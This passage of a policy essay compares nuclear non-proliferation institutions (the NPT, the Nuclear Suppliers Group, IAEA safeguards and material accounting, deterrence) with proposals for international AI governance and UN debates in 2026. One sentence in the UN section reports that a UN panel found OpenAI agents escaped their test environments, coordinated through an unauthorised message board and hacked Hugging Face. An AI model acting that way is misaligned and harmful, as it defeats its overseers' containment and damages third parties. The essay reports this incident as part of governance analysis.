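Physics doesn't set a point between 4 and 90 per cent enrichment where civilian work ends, so governments have had to agree on one. In 2015 Iran accepted a limit of 3.67 per cent for fifteen years. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched to 60 per cent. Article IV doesn't settle the matter, because it mentions peaceful nuclear energy but not enrichment. Röhrlich observes that most proliferation crises have centred on opposing views of where the line lies. She describes such thresholds as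 "the result of complex political, legal, and technical negotiations". She rejects the assumption, often made by people who contrast AI with nuclear technology, that the nuclear line was clear from the start, and the arithmetic supports her view.

### India's test and the suppliers' group

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. Indian officials called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". India had not signed the NPT, so the test did not violate it.

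India's 1974 nuclear test showed exporters that they could not rely on a promise of peaceful use alone. In 1975 seven of them (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan) began meeting in London, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed on a list of nuclear goods that they would export only if the buyer accepted safeguards, and they promised particular restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants. The group has no treaty and no power to punish anyone, so it depends on its members continuing to agree.

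The Soviet Union took part despite the Cold War, and so did France, which had not yet joined the NPT. Under American pressure, France also abandoned sales of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. But the list had gaps. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had bought much of the equipment for its secret programme from Western companies as ordinary industrial goods. The group responded with a second list, which covered dual-use items such as precision machine tools.

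In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at American urging, made an exception that let India import civilian nuclear technology while keeping its weapons and staying outside the NPT. Countries that had given up weapons to obtain the same access had reason to feel cheated.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of the companies that supplied the parts. Pakistan was losing its chance of getting a French reprocessing plant, which could have produced plutonium for a bomb, but it could now pursue one by enriching uranium.

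His buyers ordered tubes, bearings, vacuum pumps and electrical equipment separately, and rarely anything that an export official would recognise as a centrifuge. They often bought from European firms and through companies in third countries. Most of these items had other industrial uses, and some suppliers asked few questions. Pakistan was enriching uranium by the early 1980s and tested bombs in 1998.

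From the late 1980s, Khan also sold the technology. His associates supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya through trading companies in Dubai. They had parts for the Libyan order made at a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member of the suppliers' group. In October 2003, American and European authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television two months later.

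The network exposed the main weakness of supply control, which is that the number of possible suppliers grows as industrial skills spread. It also showed that a customer could have the designs and parts and still fail. Libya had spent years and a great deal of money, but much of its equipment was still in boxes, and it lacked the engineers to build a working plant from it.

### Why there are nine nuclear states

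In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states. There were four then, and there are nine today: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, and India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

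Scholars disagree about why the number stayed so low. Some stress the denial of supplies, a view that Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) indirectly supports. Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that governments signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a military threat. This pattern may partly reflect motive, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian help. Nicholas Miller was more reassuring in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), arguing that a civilian programme makes a secret military one easier to detect and gives a country more to lose from sanctions.

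Denying countries nuclear supplies cannot explain why Japan, Germany and Canada have no bombs, since they have had the skills to build them for decades. Francis Gavin's *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) places much more weight on American policy, arguing that from early in the nuclear age the United States worked to keep the bomb from its friends as well as its enemies, partly to preserve its own freedom of action. The United States offered allies protection so that they would not need their own weapons, and threatened to withdraw it if they tried to build them. South Korea and Taiwan both stopped weapons work in the 1970s under such pressure.

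Military force has a more mixed record. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, found that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a more determined programme in secret.

Many governments didn't want the bomb enough to build it. Sweden worked on a design for years and then dropped it. Nuclear weapons are expensive, alarm neighbouring countries, and are of little use in most of a middle-sized country's disputes. Forecasts like Kennedy's put too much weight on whether countries could build the bomb and too little on whether they wanted it.

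Weak demand for nuclear weapons and American protection probably explain most of the restraint among rich countries. Supply controls mattered more for countries such as Libya and Iraq, where delay gave governments time to change their minds or others time to intervene. The controls did not stop Pakistan or North Korea. The treaty's effect is hard to isolate because most countries that signed it had little intention of building a bomb anyway.

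### The 2026 review conference

The treaty's members held their eleventh review conference in New York in April and May 2026 and failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the main obstacle was a sentence in the eight-page draft stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the association that the American delegation insisted on such language. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on Iranian facilities under IAEA safeguards. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, who called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", never put the text to the members because he could see there was no consensus.

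Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that each of the two earlier failures was also caused by a single regional dispute, in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction and in 2022 over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. He concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional issues. That might produce more final documents, but for Iran, whether safeguards protect a member from attack is central to the bargain. The head of the Russian delegation, speaking to Chernenko (2026) in *Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия*, blamed Israeli and American actions.

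The treaty remains in force without a final document, and delegates from all sides expressed general support for it, but the dispute over Iran has since worsened. In September the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council, and on 12 November Iran's Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses the supreme leader, called for a review of Iran's membership of the treaty, according to Diao and Shadati (2026), in *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》*. Later that month the chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said that parliament would quickly pass a law to leave the treaty once the leadership decided to, as Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reported. If Iran leaves, it will be the second country to do so, after North Korea. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds the treaty's members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation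 and peaceful uses, the three parts of the bargain.

### Chips in return for safety rules

Several writers have proposed a similar bargain for AI, usually with advanced chips in place of uranium. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with other countries, and keeping chips, large-scale cloud computing and dangerous models from states that refuse to join. Most countries could join if they accepted the rules.

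Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the NPT's rule that members may export nuclear material only under safeguards. A country could import large quantities of the best chips only if an international AI agency had found that it followed agreed safety practices. Belfield argues that AI chips would be easier to control than nuclear goods. Each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three, all in the United States or friendly countries. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country that broke the rules could not rely on a stockpile for long.

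Both points are sound, and the Khan network would have found it much harder to buy an advanced chip factory in pieces than a centrifuge. But Belfield also compares training an AI model to enriching uranium, and this comparison is weaker because the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability keeps falling as methods improve. A kilogram of uranium at 90 per cent always takes about 193 units of separative work, given the same feed and tails. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose using limits on compute to pause AI development, and they accept that experts would have to revise any such limit regularly. Negotiators set Iran's enrichment limit of 3.67 per cent once, but a compute limit would have to be renegotiated every year or two.

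### What countries without frontier AI would receive

O'Keefe suggests that each recipient country could choose from subsidised access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training for local experts, and cash. He wants recipients to take the lead in deciding which benefits would be attractive, because many poorer countries feel that the IAEA's aid programmes delivered less than they had been led to expect.

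He also warns that a country might take the benefits and then break the agreement, keeping the chips and model weights. India did something close to this with CIRUS, the reactor Canada supplied. Canada could not shut down CIRUS remotely, but an AI company can provide a safer kind of aid by letting foreign users send requests to a model in its own data centre, because it can cut them off at any time.

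The same feature makes the offer less attractive. A country that relies on a foreign data centre depends on the goodwill of whoever runs it. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues from a Brazilian perspective that restricting access deepens this dependence. He cites research finding that only 30 countries host public cloud facilities with the chips used for AI, and that the United States and China have nearly as many of them as the rest of the world combined. For many governments, he argues, open-weight models are one of the few practical ways to build their own AI capacity.

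Open-weight models also weaken the bargain. In the 1960s, a country that wanted a reactor had to get one from a supplier or spend years building it. But a government that dislikes the terms of an AI treaty can download a model somewhat behind the frontier and run it without promising anything. The treaty's sponsors would have to offer something clearly better, or persuade developers everywhere to stop publishing strong models.

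Demand is also a problem, because most governments could do without nuclear weapons but few will want to do without a general-purpose technology such as AI. O'Keefe himself calls this the most glaring flaw in the comparison between chips and highly enriched uranium. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) proposes reducing demand directly by offering other countries useful AI applications, so that they feel less need for their own frontier computing power. This resembles the American offer of protection to allies, and it might work for countries that trust the United States. In January 2026 Israel and Qatar, which have no formal diplomatic relations, joined the same American-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026).

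The complaint of inequality would certainly return, as Belfield expects, and he mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might resent limits. An American rule of January 2025 had already divided the world into three groups for chip exports, with close allies almost unrestricted, rivals such as China shut out and most countries in between (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration withdrew the rule before it took effect.

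### Would the leading powers agree?

Some draft treaties avoid having two classes of member by restricting everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would all give up building AI far more capable than humans but keep the safe applications they already had. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the agreement's opening article follows the NPT's. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrows from the NPT in proposing a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

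A superintelligence ban that applied to every country would be fairer than the NPT, but the leading countries would have to give up much more. The nuclear powers accepted the NPT partly because it let them keep their weapons. A ban would also have to meet a far higher standard of success. Most people consider the NPT a success even though four countries outside it now have nuclear weapons. The draft superintelligence agreement rests on the view that even one superintelligence built by an outsider would be comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

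The "NPT+" of Emery-Xu and colleagues is closer to the original treaty. A limited number of actors would hold advanced AI, with shared norms for its use and arrangements to spread the benefits. Hatz suggests that such a scheme could depend less on intrusive monitoring. It would still require the leading powers to want the same thing.

Boudreaux and colleagues, whose argument Hatz summarises, argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders particularly feared a West German bomb, and American officials did not want one either. In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts of the treaty. Boudreaux and colleagues see no similar basis for an AI agreement until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean.

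The AI proposals are weakest here because the United States and the Soviet Union restricted third countries together, whereas American chip controls are aimed mainly at China, the other leading power. O'Keefe acknowledges that his scheme might at first look like COCOM, the Cold War committee through which Western countries kept advanced goods from the Soviet bloc, and he leaves open whether China could join. Belfield thinks his agency would probably begin without China, though he says his agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to chips.

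The two governments may share a narrower interest in preventing criminal groups from using AI to make a pathogen or shut down a power grid, and each could work toward that without giving up its own models. But an agreement would have to cover open-weight releases, and Chinese companies publish many of the strongest ones. China would be giving up a successful way of winning foreign users, and would probably ask for access to American chips in return.

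## Nuclear inspection and proposals for an international AI agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to build them. Since 2023, people who want international oversight of AI have often called for an equivalent agency. How well the comparison holds depends on what the agency's inspectors can measure and what happens when a government shuts them out.

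### Declarations, seals and inspections

The standard safeguards agreement works much like a financial audit. A government declares to the International Atomic Energy Agency every site that holds nuclear material and provides the design of each plant. Operators keep a ledger of the material, and the government reports every delivery, shipment and loss to the agency.

Inspectors compare the reports with the ledgers, and the ledgers with the material. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory near Vienna. Between visits they rely on seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container, and on cameras in places where someone could move material. As long as the seals are intact and the recordings complete, inspectors can trust their last measurement. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. If a seal is broken, someone has to measure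 the material again, though the break doesn't prove theft.

The inspectors' findings go to the agency's Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing dual-use technologies* that 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, while the agency's full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms. If the Board concludes that a country has broken its agreement, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which, unlike the agency, can impose sanctions or authorise force. The Board decides by majority vote, but any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto these measures.

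Those five countries are also the NPT's recognised nuclear powers, and they accept much lighter inspection. In 2024 the agency applied safeguards only at selected facilities in each of them, under voluntary agreements, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty, accept inspection only of particular materials and sites.

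### Significant quantities and the material balance

A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more). *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that these figures are larger than the amount that ends up in the weapon because they allow for losses in manufacturing.

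The agency also has timeliness goals, which set how soon inspectors should detect a diversion. The deadlines are shorter for material that needs less work to turn into a bomb: one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

In 1994 NRDC, an American environmental group, called for the agency to cut the significant quantities for weapon-usable material to about an eighth of their current values, which would lower the figure for plutonium from 8 kilograms to about 1. Experienced designers can make a bomb with much less than 8 kilograms, but a country building its first would probably use more. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms. The official figure is therefore reasonable for a country's first bomb, though it leaves little margin.

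To find out whether anything is missing, inspectors use a simple equation:

material unaccounted for = beginning inventory + receipts − shipments − ending inventory

If every measurement were perfect and nobody had taken anything, the result would be zero. It is almost never zero in a reprocessing plant, because the plutonium is dissolved in acid, and some of it sticks to the inside of pipes or leaves in the waste.

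Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to handle roughly 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. If the standard deviation of the combined measurement error at a plant that size were 1 per cent of the annual amount, the uncertainty would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

Inspectors cannot accuse a country every time the balance is slightly off. If they accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, they have to ignore any shortfall below 1.64 standard deviations, or about 132 kilograms. For a 95 per cent chance of catching a real loss, that loss has to be as far again above the alarm level:

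smallest loss reliably detected = 3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg, or about 33 significant quantities

To detect a loss of 8 kilograms with the same confidence, the plant would have to reduce its error to about 2.4 kilograms, or 0.03 per cent. If it calculated the balance every month, with the same 1 per cent error on about 667 kilograms, the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect would fall to about 22 kilograms, which is still nearly three significant quantities. An operator could also avoid detection by taking a smaller amount each month.

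This weakness is well known. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed in 1990 that the agency could not meet its own detection goals at large plutonium plants, as *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* recounts. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) reached much the same conclusion. In 2003 Japanese officials disclosed that the plutonium measured at the older Tokai plant had fallen 206 kilograms short of expectations over 25 years. They later attributed most of the gap to waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of the plutonium in the spent fuel.

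At large plants the agency therefore adds cameras, monitors on tanks and pipes, and inspectors who are present whenever the plant runs. Anyone stealing material would have to evade these measures as well as the accounting. No country is known to have built a bomb with material it secretly removed from a fully safeguarded plant. Governments that cheated found it easier to work at sites the inspectors did not visit.

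### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the agency sweeping rights to search the country. Inspectors then uncovered a large weapons programme, part of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that earlier inspectors had never entered. At other sites, Iraqi engineers had been enriching uranium with giant electromagnets, a method the Manhattan Project had used at Oak Ridge and other countries had dropped as wasteful.

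Iraq had also planned to exploit the interval between inspections. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, the government ordered a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel and make a single bomb before the International Atomic Energy Agency could respond, but the Gulf War interrupted the work.

Inspectors had missed the secret sites largely because their job was to check the declared ones. *Nonproliferation, Safeguards, and Export Controls*, a set of lecture slides, links this to how governments negotiated the standard agreement. Countries without nuclear weapons expected nuclear energy to become crucial to their economies, and worried that intrusive inspections would hamper their industries or give the nuclear powers a commercial advantage. So they limited the agency to the minimum information it needed and access to a few "strategic points" in each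 plant. With some exceptions, inspectors got used to asking few questions.

In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement for countries. Those that sign must also declare uranium mines, research on making nuclear fuel and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit undeclared locations to resolve a question, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces with cotton cloths. A laboratory can find a single particle of uranium on a cloth and measure how enriched it is.

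The agency's conclusions about a country depend on which agreements the country has accepted. For 2021, it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 72 countries that had the protocol, and it was still looking into possible undeclared activities in 60 others. For 45 countries without the protocol, it could conclude only that the material they had declared was in peaceful use.

### North Korea's plutonium

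North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. The inspectors tested this claim by analyzing samples. One form of plutonium decays into the element americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium present shows when someone last purified the plutonium. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over about three years, so it could have had much more than it admitted.

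In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two sites that appeared to store waste from the undeclared work. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The Board referred the case to the Security Council, which only urged North Korea to reconsider. In 1994 the United States negotiated a freeze on plutonium production, and inspectors monitored the freeze until North Korea expelled them at the end of 2002. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

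The inspectors had done their job well, working from a few samples and within months of arriving. Other governments had clear warning and more than a decade to respond, but no penalty they were willing to use outweighed what North Korea hoped to gain. Inspectors went back in 2007, and North Korea expelled them again in 2009. The agency has had no access since, and in November 2026 it reported that the country was expanding an enrichment plant, according to Euronews' *North Korea expanding its uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026).

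### Iran after the bombing

In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in Iran. Inspectors confirmed violations, the Board referred the case to the Security Council, and years of sanctions and negotiation led to the 2015 agreement. The agreement limited enrichment and gave the agency more access in Iran than the Additional Protocol provides, including to workshops that made centrifuge parts. Wasil and colleagues note that inspectors confirmed Iran kept to the terms at first after the United States withdrew in 2018, and that Iran began to break them as American sanctions tightened. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021 and removed many of the agency's cameras in 2022.

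On 12 June 2025 the Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and the same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes that strikes hit Iranian nuclear facilities again in the war that began in February 2026.

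Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, an undamaged power station. The main concern is 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. At that level it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) notes that the figure is an estimate for 13 June 2025. Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how much remains or where it is.

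The two sides disagree about who is responsible. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board that no technical obstacle prevented inspections and accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring while President Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear sites again. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reported that Iran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, and stressed that what inspectors learn must stay confidential. The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect.

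Iran was still legally required to admit inspectors after the attacks, and it had reduced their access for years beforehand. But after two wars, its fear that inspections could help an attacker choose targets is hard to dismiss. The bombing wrecked the known enrichment plants and also ended the agency's continuity of knowledge about the uranium that mattered most.

### What an AI agency would count

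In 2023, OpenAI's founders proposed an AI counterpart to the IAEA, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, later backed a similar idea. Belfield's proposal for an International AI Agency is more detailed than either. Like the IAEA, the agency would promote research and share benefits as well as carry out inspections. It would certify and monitor national regulators, which would deal with companies directly.

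Belfield would build the system on things that companies and governments can declare:

- Chips: each advanced chip would have a unique identity in a registry. Inspectors would follow chips from owner to owner and carry out random checks.
- Data centres: owners of the largest would report how their chips were being used. Inspectors could visit to compare the reports with the hardware and look for tampering.
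- Training runs: a developer would notify its government before a very large run, and might later have to show that the run was acceptably safe. The usual threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether a company's chips are in use without seeing what they are computing. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run.

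A significant quantity of chips might be roughly 29,000 Nvidia H100s, which could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. The H100, introduced in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Training might achieve 40 per cent of that rate, so the run would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.

Inspectors could count 29,000 chips exactly, whereas the operators of a plutonium plant cannot measure their stock to within ten bombs' worth. However, a company could train a forbidden model without removing any chips, so counting them would not reveal the violation. The agency would therefore depend much more than nuclear inspectors do on monitoring use. Experts would also have to revise the threshold number of chips regularly, as with any limit on compute.

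### Objections and replies

Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) argues that nuclear technology and AI are too different for the same governance model to work for both. For instance, material balance accounting, which inspectors use to detect missing nuclear material, would not reveal that someone had copied an AI model's weights, because the originals would still be there.

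Belfield replies that frontier models have to be trained in data centres that are huge, expensive and few. He expected that an agency could concentrate on five to ten companies. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This approach works well for models that nobody has trained yet, but it doesn't help with published or stolen weights. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company could be expected to keep its weights safe from organised criminals or dishonest employees. He also accepts that his case would be much weaker if developers learned to spread training across many smaller sites or needed far less compute.

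Another objection is that AI technologies "evolve faster than diplomatic consensus can form", in the words of the Stimson Center, an American think tank. Governments took more than three years to turn Eisenhower's proposal into a working nuclear agency, and six to agree on the Additional Protocol after Iraq had exposed the gap. Defenders of an agency can reply that the IAEA's Board does not need unanimity, and Wasil and colleagues recommend giving any AI body enough technical staff to track breakthroughs and adapt its rules. Belfield would start before there is a global treaty, with safety tests by national institutes that already cooperate, and add monitoring and trial inspections later. That would be quicker, but the countries most likely to cheat could stay out at first.

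Enforcement is the hardest problem. The nuclear agency could not make North Korea comply, and an AI agency would probably have no more power. Belfield proposes cutting off chips as a penalty, which could hurt a country that imports them. It would work much less well against the United States or China, which lead in AI and can each veto action by the Security Council. The nuclear agency also hardly inspects the countries that have bombs, though it inspects other countries thoroughly. An AI agency that did the same would miss most of the laboratories it was meant to inspect.

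An inspectorate without enforcement powers can still be useful. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and Wasil and colleagues note that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors exposed the work. The United States later rejected a proposed inspection system, partly to protect companies' commercial secrets, and AI companies could raise the same objection. The chemical weapons treaty is a more encouraging precedent because its inspectors routinely visit private chemical plants, and one government can request an inspection in another's territory.

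### The United Nations in 2026

Governments are not close to creating such an agency. The Security Council has held formal meetings on AI since July 2023, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Its meeting on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France called the meeting. It argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibilities because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said the world must regulate AI now, just as it had regulated the atom.

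Amodei came closest to asking for nuclear-style verification. He proposed systems that would let states assess frontier models and check one another's commitments, starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he also called for licensing of frontier AI. Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was more worried that a few companies and countries would control the technology. He asked for mandatory sharing of full records of AI agents' actions and for more open-source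 AI.

The American government rejected anything like a global regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This was settled policy. In June Jacob Helberg had introduced a Declaration on AI Opportunity and said that governments should not approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

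China is more open to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that developing countries should have a greater say. He also criticised exclusive technology blocs that force countries to choose sides, and called for open-source development, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Both positions suit China, which faces American chip controls and whose companies publish many strong models.

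China has also promoted an institution of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Fu called it the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI and invited more countries to join, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of his speech. He presented it as an open platform for cooperation and did not mention inspections.

So far the UN has mainly contributed expert advice. The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, and Bengio co-chairs it. In September 2026 the panel published an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face in July. Such reports can give governments a shared set of facts, but the panel has no right to enter a data centre or demand a company's records. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think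 tank, said in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) that the UN was "not in the driver's seat" on AI but had not been thrown out of the car. Meanwhile, the United States and China were dealing directly with each other over how to report AI incidents.

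## Deterrence and arms control between nuclear rivals

Fear of nuclear retaliation did most to restrain the United States and the Soviet Union. From 1972 they also made arms control agreements, which each side checked for itself, and they never let an international agency count their bombs. People who write about AI now draw on both deterrence and arms control, usually with China in the Soviet Union's place.

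### Second-strike forces and mutual vulnerability

Deterrence means using a threat to persuade an opponent not to act. A threat to retaliate with nuclear weapons works only if enough of them would survive a surprise attack. In the 1950s most American and Soviet bombs depended on aircraft at known airfields, so a government that struck first might have hoped to escape retaliation. Both countries therefore built second-strike forces, weapons that could survive an attack and hit back. Missile submarines were the most secure. The first American one went on patrol in 1960, and the Soviet navy could not reliably find it.

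An attack on such a force would have to be almost perfect to succeed. If it destroyed 95 per cent of an opponent's 1,000 warheads, the other 50 could still destroy 50 cities. When both sides have second-strike forces, neither can protect itself by attacking first. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction.

A country can deter a nuclear rival without an enormous arsenal. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), the former Pentagon officials Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith gave estimates from the 1960s that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 76 per cent of Soviet industry. Doubling the number of warheads would have raised those figures to only 39 and 77 per cent. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads anyway.

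Missile defences could upset this balance. A country that struck first would need to stop only the few missiles its opponent had left, so even a modest defence might make an attack tempting. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the superpowers agreed to stay vulnerable by limiting themselves to two defended sites each, later reduced to one.

### What nuclear threats have achieved

Nuclear weapons have probably discouraged invasions of the countries that own them, although nobody can know how many invasions would have happened without them. They have been less useful for forcing concessions from other governments. While the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

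Two studies published in 2013, in the same issue of *International Organization*, tried to measure this and seem to disagree. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened force. Nuclear states got what they demanded about 20 per cent of the time, and other states about 32 per cent. After allowing for other differences between the cases, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that having the bomb helped. They argued that threats work best when the state making them could seize what it wants or carry out the threat with little harm to itself. A nuclear weapon is a poor way to capture territory, and using one would do the state enormous political damage and might provoke retaliation.

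Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* looked only at crises between nuclear states. It covered 20 crises involving 26 pairs of opponents, and counted each pair once from each side to make 52 observations. The state with the larger arsenal achieved its aims in about 54 per cent of cases, and the state with the smaller one in about 15 per cent. Kroenig argues that this is because a leader whose country would suffer less in a nuclear war is willing to run greater risks.

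Both results could be true. Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether having nuclear weapons helps a state extract concessions, while Kroenig asked whether a larger arsenal helps when both sides have them, and he also counted states that successfully defended what they already held. Kroenig's evidence is weaker because several of his pairs of states come from the same crisis and the United States is often the side with the larger arsenal. Both studies also miss demands so obviously hopeless or irresistible that nobody made a threat. The safest reading is that nuclear weapons are much better at protecting what a state has than at helping it gain anything new.

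The bomb's weakness as a tool of coercion is some reason to doubt that a lead in AI would let one country dictate to the rest. But Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation for that weakness may not apply to AI. A government could use AI to shut down a rival's power grid for a day, or to run drones that capture territory, without killing millions of people. Carrying out such threats would have less severe consequences than carrying out nuclear ones, so they would be easier to believe.

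### Attacks on nuclear programmes

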